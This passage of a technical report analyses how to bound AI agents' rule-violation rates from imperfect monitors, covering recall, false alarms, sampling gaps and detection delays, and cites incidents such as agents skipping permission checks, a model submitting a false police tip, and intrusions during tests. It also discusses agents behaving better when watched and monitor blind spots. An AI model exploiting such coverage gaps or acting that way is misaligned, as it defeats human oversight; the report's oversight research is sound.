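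Hoeffding's inequality requires so many runs because it allows for the most variable case, a violation rate of 50%. The exact binomial bound does much better when violations are rare. If reviewers find k violations, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which they would have had only a 5% chance of finding k or fewer. When k is zero, this means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

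By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate after 3,000 runs without a violation is 0.1%. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.2%. One violation in 3,000 runs raises the exact bound to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

The true failure rate may be far below a bound of 0.1%, and the test that produced the bound may not have been able to detect an improvement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favours one rate over another. With 520 test prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A clean result on such a test would therefore give almost no support to a developer's claim to have halved a rate of 0.1%.

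These formulas also assume independent runs. If the 3,000 runs consist of 300 tasks repeated ten times each, runs of the same task may succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 1,580 independent runs, and the bound rises to 0.19%. If runs of the same task always had the same result, they would count as 300, and the bound would be 1%. Kaur regards the correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly. She adds that a hundred attempts by a human tester count as one trial if each attempt builds on the last.

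The bound applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Legay and Delahaye warn that the method can't handle choices with no known probabilities. Three thousand clean runs on last month's requests therefore bound the violation rate for similar requests, not for the most dangerous request a user could make.

### Stopping early

If the evidence becomes clear early, a company can save runs with the sequential test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. Say the company would accept a violation rate of 0.1% but not 0.3%. After m runs with k violations, it calculates how much better the higher rate explains the results:

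Λ = (0.003/0.001)ᵏ × (0.997/0.999)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

Each violation triples Λ, and each clean run reduces it by 0.2%. To keep the chance of either mistake at about 5%, the company rejects the agent when Λ reaches 19 and accepts it when Λ falls to 1/19. It can accept after 1,470 clean runs in a row, or reject after three violations in the first 178 runs. The test takes about 2,900 runs on average if the true rate is 0.1% and about 2,000 if it is 0.3%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits takes about 5,200. If the true rate is between 0.1% and 0.3%, the test may give either answer, so the company should choose the two rates so that either decision is acceptable for any rate between them.

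A company can't get the same benefit by recalculating the ordinary 95% bound after every run and stopping when it likes the result. Each recalculation is another opportunity to get a low bound by chance, so the bound can be wrong well over 5% of the time. If the company has a fixed archive of recordings, it can't extend the test once it has read them all. Legay and Delahaye point out that the error limits can't be chosen in advance in this case. The company has to accept whatever precision it can get from the archive.

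### When the checker misses violations

So far, the calculations have assumed that a checker recognises every violation. Let r be the monitor's recall, f its false alarm rate and π the share of runs that contain a violation. The monitor flags a run with probability

F = rπ + f(1 − π)

If it flags none of n runs, the rule of three limits F to about 3/n. Since rπ can't be larger than F,

π ≤ 3/(n·r)

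This holds whatever the false alarm rate is. For 3,000 runs with no flags, the bounds are:

| Recall | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 87% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2% |
| Unknown | None |

If the monitor's recall is unknown, the failure rate can't be bounded, because a monitor with zero recall would flag nothing even if every run contained a violation. Reading more transcripts doesn't help. The company has to establish a minimum for the recall, r, and any measurement of r has its own margin of error. Suppose the monitor caught 18 of 20 labelled violations. If its true recall were below 68%, the chance of it doing that well would be at most 2.5%. Allowing another 2.5% for sampling error in the 3,000 runs gives a combined upper bound of 0.18% on the failure rate, compared with 0.11% if recall were known to be exactly 90%.

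A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate should flag about 30 of 3,000 harmless runs, and the chance that it flags none is less than one in a trillion. A company that sees no flags across that many runs should suspect that the monitor has stopped working or that its alarms aren't reaching anyone.

### An ordering agent with no reported failures

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares an automated quality check with human review of full transcripts from a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, while the human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch of test conversations, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that the human review identified, a recall of 22% (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). Estimated recall across batches was roughly 18%.

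The check found no failures in 100 conversations, which would bound the failure rate at 3% if it caught every failure. But it had caught none of the 23 defects, a result compatible with any recall from zero to about 13%. If the same recall applied to whole conversations, a recall of 13% would raise the bound to 23%, and a recall of zero would leave no bound.

The language model that judged the conversations had often flagged the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the step where a customer confirms an order. The scoring form had no category for such problems, so the model filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". Even a correct category would not have triggered a failure, because the software that decided whether a conversation had failed didn't use the scores, only crashes, missing replies and a few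 fixed tests. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the software reported 121 failures, all because the agent had not replied, which shows that a check can raise many alarms and still have zero recall for the problem that matters.

These were quality defects in one company's agent, and the test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so the 18% isn't an estimate for safety monitors in general. The check was worst at finding defects that, like the invented password leak, depended on comparing several turns, such as when a customer mentions a dairy allergy after putting a latte in the cart. Testing only the language model, and not the whole process, would have given a much higher recall.

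### Correcting for false alarms

When a monitor does raise alarms, the company can solve the equation for F to estimate the violation rate:

π = (F − f)/(r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. The correction subtracts the flags expected from harmless runs, then scales up the rest to account for missed violations. It fails when recall equals the false alarm rate, because flags are then equally common in harmful and harmless runs.

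Suppose a monitor flags 1% of runs and has 87% recall, close to the figures Anthropic gave in April for its newer first-stage monitor. The estimate of the true failure rate then depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0.12% |
| 0.99% | 0.012% |
| 1.1% | −0.12% |

A change of 0.09 percentage points in the false alarm rate changes the estimate tenfold. The company would need about 47,000 runs verified as harmless to measure a rate near 1% that precisely with 95% confidence. A violation rate can't be negative, so the negative estimate means that the company overestimated the false alarm rate or that the sample contained, by chance, unusually few flags.

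Edwards and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty came from the false alarm rate, which an earlier study measured on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the confidence interval that Rogan and Gladen originally proposed is also unreliable because it assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution.

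A company can avoid most of this problem by having people check the flags. Suppose the monitor flags 100 of 10,000 sessions and reviewers confirm 10 as violations. With a recall of 0.87, the estimated violation rate is 10/(0.87 × 10,000), or 0.11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06% to 0.21% if the recall figure is right. The false alarm rate no longer matters, because the reviewers have removed the false alarms. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with a false alarm rate measured on 2,000 harmless sessions, would have a margin of error of more than half a percentage point. The company still needs a figure for recall, and if the monitor flags nothing, neither method improves on the bound of 3/(n·r).

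### Testing against a limit with a noisy judge

Sometimes a company only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses a language model as the judge. The test requires a large set of outputs that only the judge has labelled and a small calibration set that people have labelled too.

1. Estimate the judge's recall and false alarm rate from the calibration set.
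2. Convert the limit on the true failure rate, L, into the flag rate that the judge would produce at that limit: f + (r − f)L.
3. Subtract a safety margin that allows for chance variation in the large set and for errors in the estimates of r and f.
4. Certify the model only if the judge flags a smaller share of the large set than the result.

For a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model, the margin is

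1.645 × √[F_L(1 − F_L)/n + L²·r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − L)²·f(1 − f)/m₀]

where F_L is the flag rate from the second step, n is the size of the large set, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failures and successes in the calibration set.

Suppose the limit is 25%, the judge has 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and the calibration set has 25 failures and 75 successes. The judge would flag 30% of outputs at the limit. With 10,000 outputs in the large set, the margin is 5 percentage points, so the judge must flag less than 25% of outputs, which corresponds to a true failure rate below about 19%. If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true rate of about 24% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call the performance lost by having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap".

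The paper describes the 5% limit on wrong certifications as valid for finite samples, but its theorem adds error terms that disappear only as all the sets become large. The true chance of a wrong certification may therefore be somewhat above 5% when the calibration set is small. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, wrong certifications stayed at about the intended level. When the judge was good, the test certified more of the acceptable models than a test using only the human labels, but it could do worse with a poor judge.

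The researchers warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures. The margin is also a problem at low failure rates. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, the judge has 87% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and there are 10,000 judged runs and a calibration set of 20 violations and 2,000 harmless runs. The judge would flag 1.09% of runs from an agent at the limit. The margin is 0.40 percentage points, so an agent passes only if the judge flags less than 0.68% of its runs. An agent that never breaks the rule would usually fail, because the judge would still flag about 1% of its runs. Giving that agent a 50% chance of passing would take about 77,000 judged runs and as many verified harmless ones.

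False alarms slow a sequential test in the same way. With this judge, true violation rates of 0.1% and 0.3% produce flag rates of 1.09% and 1.26%, which are much harder to tell apart. For a safe agent, the average length of Wald's test rises from about 2,900 runs to about 21,000, even if the company knows the judge's error rates exactly.

### Getting more from a few human labels

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with several methods that use the same two sets of labels more efficiently. One of them, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled sample from its flag rate on all outputs. If the judge flags 30% of all outputs, and in the sample it flags 10 percentage points more than people do, the estimate is 20%. A refinement calculates from the sample how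 often flagged and unflagged outputs are real failures, then applies these two proportions to the whole set.

For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues prove that this refinement has the lowest possible variance in large samples. Ordinary prediction-powered inference has the next lowest, and the Rogan-Gladen correction has the highest of the three. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the refined method. In estimates of how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, the best methods gave intervals about 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen.

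These results don't carry over easily to rare violations. The lowest failure rate in the simulations was 10%, and the methods assume that people label a random sample. At a violation rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 200 runs has a 67% chance of containing no violations. Such a sample provides no information about how often the judge misses violations. The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage here because it uses recall and the false alarm rate separately, so the company can measure recall on a collection made up entirely of violations.

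*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the variance further by restricting how bad the judge can be. The method finds the failure rate, recall and false alarm rate that together best explain the human and judge labels, but restricts recall and the false alarm rate to ranges calculated from the human labels. By default these are 75% intervals, so they will often exclude the true value. The researchers accept this bias because the estimates vary less from sample to sample. On real data, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels. With enough data, a fixed wrong assumption about the judge would make the method worse than one without restrictions, because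 more data reduces variance but not bias.

Their analysis also explains why false alarms matter so much in the table above. If the violation rate is π, a small mistake in the assumed false alarm rate shifts the estimate (1 − π)/π times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed recall. At a violation rate of 0.2%, that is 499 times as much.

### Where labelled violations come from

Measuring a monitor's recall requires known violations. A company that has 20 violations a month and never finds half of them will have few real examples to test with. It can collect past incidents, ask people to provoke violations in exercises, plant harmful actions in ordinary transcripts, or have a language model write complete examples. The company can't use incidents the monitor found to estimate how many it misses, so it needs incidents that were discovered another way, such as through an outside complaint,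 though these may be unusually easy to notice.

People also miss violations. When Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations independently, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were over real defects that one person had missed. If a company's reviewers mistakenly label violations as harmless, the monitor's correct flags on them count as false alarms. At low violation rates, even a few of these labeling mistakes can distort the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

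The greater danger is that planted violations differ from real ones. If a monitor catches 87% of planted violations but only 20% of real ones, 3,000 runs without a flag appear to bound the violation rate at 0.11%, when the correct bound is 0.5%. Planting more violations would make the 87% estimate more precise but would not correct this error. If half of the real violations resembled the planted ones and the monitor caught 10% of the rest, its true recall would be about 49% and the bound 0.21%. This calculation requires knowing what share of real violations resemble the planted ones.

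Kaur likewise argues that a clean test result sets no limit on how often harmful outputs occur in use if they occur only in situations that the test prompts almost never include. She compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show how well the collections represent real attacks. She recommends testing each test procedure on a model known to have the problem, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the problem. Even that detection rate will be too optimistic if the model under test behaves better when it recognises a test.

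If a company has measured recall separately for accidents, deliberate exercises and past incidents, it can calculate the bound from the lowest of the three recalls. This protects against an unfavourable mix of those types, but not against a type the company didn't test.

### Choosing extra runs to fill gaps in the logs

Existing logs may contain few runs of the kind that matters most, especially when the company is about to deploy a new agent that behaves differently from the old one. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, present a method for choosing a small number of extra test runs, or probes, to fill such gaps. The aim is to estimate how well the new agent would perform by reweighting data from the old logs and the probes. For each combination of situation and action, let d be its share of the new agent's activity and q its share of the available data.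 The method minimises

Ψ = Σ d²/q

The average squared error is at most a constant times Ψ divided by the number of runs. Ψ has a minimum of 1, which it reaches when the data match the new agent's behaviour exactly, and it becomes very large if the data almost never include something the new agent does often.

Suppose a new agent would spend 20% of its steps using the network, but only 1% of the steps in the old logs do so. Then Ψ = 0.8²/0.99 + 0.2²/0.01, or about 4.6. If a tenth of the data came from ordinary runs of the new agent, Ψ would fall to 2.0. If that tenth came instead from probes that spent 80% of their steps on the network, Ψ would fall to 1.2. The probes can't consist entirely of network use, because an agent has to take other steps before it can use the network. Li and colleagues therefore consider only behaviour that is possible in the environment. They collect the probes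 in three rounds and update their estimates after each.

In a small grid game, the researchers combined 100 logged runs with 5 probes to estimate a score whose true value was about 3. The average squared error was 8.5 when the probes acted at random, 0.74 when they used the new agent and 0.09 when the method chose their behaviour. With 200 probes, the last two were almost equally accurate. In a driving simulator based on real traffic, adding 50 probes with chosen behaviour to 1,000 logged runs reduced the typical error by about 70% compared with the logs alone, and by about half compared with 50 runs of the new driving system. With only 500 logged runs and 100 probes, running the new system did slightly better.

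None of these agents was a language model. The method estimates an average score, not the probability of a rare violation, and the researchers leave estimating unusually bad outcomes to future work. The method also needs a manageable list of situations and the probability that the new agent takes each action, neither of which is available for a typical coding agent.

A company can still use a simpler form of the idea by testing the kinds of session in which a violation is possible. In the invented example, breaking the upload rule takes both a credentials access and an upload, and only 5% of sessions contain a record of either. Suppose the company tests the agent 3,000 times on tasks like those and a perfect checker finds no violations. The violation rate for such sessions is then at most 0.1%. If no other session can break the rule, the overall rate is at most 0.005%. Reaching that bound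 with randomly chosen tasks would require 60,000 runs. If the checker's recall is 20%, the overall bound is 0.025%. Both overall bounds assume that the untested 95% of sessions contain no violations. If lost log entries hid a violation in one in every 1,000 of those sessions, those violations alone would make the overall rate 0.095%, which is 19 times the bound for a perfect checker.

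## From separate losses to an overall safety probability

A company that has measured each kind of loss still has to combine them. A violation leads to useful action only if software logs it, the company selects its transcript, a monitor flags it, any later filters keep the flag, a person recognises it as a violation, and somebody then acts in time. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a violation passes the first five stages, and a is the chance that somebody then acts in time.

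### Multiplying the stages

Suppose the company in the invented example logs everything and puts a random 25% of its sessions before a monitor with 90% recall. A filter keeps 80% of the violations that the monitor flags, and reviewers recognise 90% of those that reach them. The first three rates are close to ones that Anthropic published in April 2026, although Anthropic samples exchanges and not whole sessions. The reviewers' 90% is an assumption. The detection probability is

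d = 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.162

or about 16%.

Multiplying the rates is exact if each one refers to violations that have already passed every earlier stage. Companies usually measure the stages separately, on whatever test violations they have, so the product can be wrong. Suppose half of the violations are conspicuous and always get through the monitor, the filter and the reviewers, while the subtle half get through with chances of 80%, 60% and 80%. The average rates are 90%, 80% and 90%, which multiply to 65%, but 69% of violations get through all three stages because each stage loses only subtle ones.

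A company that knows only the three averages can still calculate a range for d. If no violation would fail at more than one stage, the losses add up to 40%, and 60% of violations pass all three stages. If the losses overlap as much as possible, 80% pass. Random selection doesn't depend on anything in the session, so the company can multiply both limits by 25%, which puts d between 15% and 20%.

Errors in the rates themselves matter more. The filter's 80% comes from a test with five transcripts, and its confidence interval of 28% to 99% would put d anywhere from 6% to 20%. A better test would plant 100 violations in transcripts that the monitor is certain to read, then count how many the reviewers recognise. If they recognised 65, multiplying by the sampling rate would give a d of 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 19%. Planting the violations before the random draw would give a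 wider interval, about 9% to 25% if reviewers recognised 16, because the test would then also be estimating the sampling rate, which the company already knows exactly.

### Ten violations instead of one

An agent that breaks a rule once may do it again, and the company needs to recognise only one violation to know that it has a problem. How much repetition helps depends on whether the losses are independent. A recall of 90% could mean that the monitor has a 10% chance of missing any given violation, or that it always misses a particular kind that makes up 10% of violations. In the second case, the monitor will keep missing that kind however often the agent repeats it.

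| What the violations share | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Result | With 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − (1 − 0.162)¹⁰ | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| The monitor's blind spot | 0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.18)¹⁰] | 78% | 90% |
| All losses except sampling | 0.648 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) | 61% | 65% |
| All losses | 0.162 | 16% | 16% |

In the second row, 0.18 is the chance that a violation is sampled, kept and recognised if the monitor can see that kind of violation. The last row applies when, for example, all the violations are in one session, which the monitor either reads or doesn't. Reviewers recognise 1.6 of the ten violations on average in every row, but shared losses make them more likely to find either several or none.

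Some evidence suggests that monitors' misses share causes. Anthropic's monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used one human tester's best strategy, while several other strategies largely failed. The quality check on the drinks-ordering agent repeatedly missed shopping-cart defects, all for the same reason, because the software did not use the scores that might have revealed them. A company can test for this by planting several violations of each kind and checking whether the misses cluster.

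Even the 83% is not a safety probability, because catching one violation doesn't undo the other nine. If the first catch immediately led to a fix that prevented any later violations, about five of the ten would still happen when losses are independent, and about six when all losses except sampling are shared.

### The stage that most repays improvement

As before, let 20 of the company's 10,000 monthly sessions contain a violation, and let detection lead to timely action 40% of the time. The safety probability for one session is

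S = 1 − 0.002 × (1 − 0.162 × 0.4) = 0.9981.

That is barely above the 0.998 with no monitoring. The company stops or reverses 1.3 of the 20 violations. If sessions are independent, the chance of a month with no unstopped violations is less than one in 100 million.

| Stage raised to 100% | Current rate | Violations stopped or reversed each month |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.3 |
| Share of sessions read | 25% | 5.2 |
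| Action in time | 40% | 3.2 |
| Retention by the filter | 80% | 1.6 |
| Monitor's recall | 90% | 1.4 |
| Reviewers' recognition | 90% | 1.4 |

Raising a stage's probability from x to y multiplies the number of violations stopped by y/x, so the weakest stage, here sampling, offers the most room for improvement. Perfecting all the other stages in the table would stop 5.0 violations a month, slightly fewer than reading every session and changing nothing else.

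Reading every session would also send four times as many flags to the filter and the reviewers. If the extra work halved the share of violations that reviewers recognise, the 5.2 would fall to 2.6. Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, when automated checks on the environments it uses to train its models flagged faults faster than staff could deal with them. Anthropic found that in some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

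### When a coverage gap acts like lower recall

For a single violation, Anthropic's April view that its coverage gaps act much like a fixed reduction in recall is correct if violations are as common in unread traffic as in traffic that the monitor reads. If they are w times as common in unread traffic, and the monitor reads a share c of all traffic, then

share of violations in the traffic it reads = c / [c + w(1 − c)].

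| How much more common violations are in unread traffic | 80% coverage | 99.9% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 80% | 99.9% |
| 3.7 times | 52% | 99.6% |
| 100 times | 4% | 91% |

The 3.7 comes from Ghosh's experiment, where cheating was 3.7 times as common without a notice of recording as with one, though the prospect of being caught may not explain the difference. If behaviour does depend on being watched, 80% coverage quickly loses its value, as the table shows, but the effect is much smaller at 99.9%.

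Violations can also be concentrated in unmonitored activity even when the agent doesn't know that it is unmonitored. The models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse of released models. Anthropic later explained that these tests are also unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they reward persistence in working around obstacles and are run many thousands of times. Anthropic's April argument was about everyday internal use, not evaluations, but a company that applied the same discount to all its traffic would have overestimated its chance of catching these incidents.

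If the unread 20% of sessions all come from one team's agents, and so do all the violations, repetition doesn't help either, because the monitor reads none of the sessions with violations.

The most serious error arises when a company uses watched sessions to estimate what happens in unwatched ones. If an agent breaks a rule in one of every 10,000 watched sessions and one of every 100 unwatched ones, then 10,000 sessions with 80% coverage would contain an average of 0.8 violations in the watched sessions and 20 in the rest. Even with a perfect monitor, a company that corrected only for coverage would estimate one violation in total, when the true average is about 21. To correct the estimate, the company would have to read some of the normally unread traffic without giving the agent any sign that it was doing so.

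Anthropic expected that Mythos Preview, if it ever chose to attack, would usually not exploit the known weaknesses. An agent that exploited them in just under half of its attacks would be consistent with that expectation, but would cut the chance of catching an average attack almost in half.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI reads far more of its traffic, announcing in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor received the full context, including everything the agent had seen and done and its written reasoning. The system sent more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes. It had found agents trying to upload files to the public internet, among other things, but no sabotage. The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1%, came mostly from custom or local setups.

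With that coverage and the invented company's other rates, d would be about 65% instead of 16%. But OpenAI's figure covers coding traffic, not every use of its agents, and the 30-minute limit applies only to cases the monitor has already rated severe. That limit is also on the time until a case goes to a reviewer, not the time until somebody stops or reverses the harm.

OpenAI also has other monitors, including older models, check each trajectory. This reduces the risk that a model overlooks violations by another copy of itself. Two monitors with 90% recall would together catch 99% of violations if their misses were independent, but only 90% if they missed the same violations.

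GovAI concludes, in the report from its fellowship programme, that outsiders can't assess how well either company's offline monitoring works overall. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees flagged independently. As GovAI points out, that reveals little if employees notice only obvious cases. Anthropic has published more about individual stages, but its test of the filter ended when a summary reached a researcher and didn't measure whether the researcher recognised the violation. GovAI knows of no other company that has published information about its offline monitoring. It recommends that companies:

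1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, separately for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of test attacks that the pipeline sends to human reviewers;
3. report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make test attacks resemble the real attacks they might face.

An outsider could estimate d for each type of deployment by multiplying the first three figures. The fourth would help in estimating a, and the fifth determines whether the second and third are informative. Accidents need their own tests, because a pipeline that escalates every planted attack may still discard an accidental password leak. The list also has no figure for the first stage of the chain. A company can calculate what share of its outputs it monitors, but only for the outputs it knows about.

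### Agents and alarms that left no record

The chain can fail at its first stage, as it did with the unlogged agents that deleted computing jobs at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and outdated instructions led the agent to start helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks. For these agents, d was zero, no matter how good the monitor, filter and reviewers were.

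Visible damage, such as missing jobs, can alert people to a problem, but nothing goes missing when a password is copied. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the helpers from skipping the checks. By the end of August, it was building others to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. When it published the risk report, its offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

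A single setting can also disable several stages at once. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside workers give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so no flag reached a reviewer. These classifiers guard against misuse by people, but an agent monitor could fail in the same way.

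If a classifier and its log each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, both will be down at once 0.01% of the time. If one setting controls both, they fail together 1% of the time, or 100 times as often. Operators who see no flags then can't tell whether the traffic is harmless or the classifier is off. Sending a known violation through the system every day would reveal the fault within a day.

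Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything that people had typed during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate tests and 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 flagged the conversations that mattered. If the company had deleted transcripts after 30 days, it could have checked only the last month. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems that it didn't know about.

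### How long detection takes

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, where the model filled in the tip form and falsely stated that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, reports that Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

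The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A monitor that checked the transcript against those instructions might have let the tip pass, so a larger sample or faster reviewers might not have shortened the delay.

The police had not known about the tip. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that their records showed it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The recipient's spam filter, not Anthropic's monitoring, kept it from wasting investigators' time. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

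Other incidents from 2026 took anywhere from days to months to find.

| Incident | When it happened | When staff found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Earliest of the three intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 23 July or soon after | At least 12 weeks |
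| Intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 6 to 8 months |

Violations that nobody has found can't appear in such a table, so it understates the typical delay, as does an average of the delays for detected violations. A pipeline that found 10% of violations within an hour and never found the rest would have a measured average delay of less than an hour. Companies could instead report the share of all planted violations that reviewers recognise within an hour, a day and a week, counting as failures any that they never recognise.

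### Harms that late detection can reverse

How much a delay matters depends on the harm. The following table shows, for three invented violations, the chance that a response still comes in time. In the first, a password is on a public site, and each day there is a 50% chance that a stranger uses it if nobody has yet. In the second, an agent has put a security flaw into software that the company will release in 14 days. In the third, an agent has deleted the only copy of a database.

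| Delay before action | Leaked password | Flaw in unreleased software | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 day | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 days | 0.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 72 days | Almost 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the password, the company's 40% chance of timely action would correspond to a delay of about 32 hours. Cutting the delay to 30 minutes would more than double the number of leaks it reverses, but would make no difference to the other two violations. For the flaw, the company would do better to spend the time on a more thorough review before the release.

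Once the database has been deleted, a is zero, so offline monitoring can't raise that session's safety probability, though it can still help prevent the next deletion. Anthropic likewise describes its offline monitoring as a significant layer of defence against threats "that we can recover from". If 5 of the invented company's 20 monthly violations were irreversible, even perfect and immediate offline detection would leave those 5. Stopping them requires a control that acts before the tool call runs, such as a blocking monitor or a person's approval.

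A company can also change how quickly a harm becomes irreversible. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which makes stealing a model's weights (the files that contain what it has learned) slower and easier to detect. At an assumed limit of 10 megabytes per second, copying 2 terabytes would take about 56 hours, so an alarm after a day could still interrupt the theft. For the database, the equivalent precaution is a backup that the agent can't alter. The company could then restore the data even if it discovered the deletion a week later, although it would lose changes made since the last backup.
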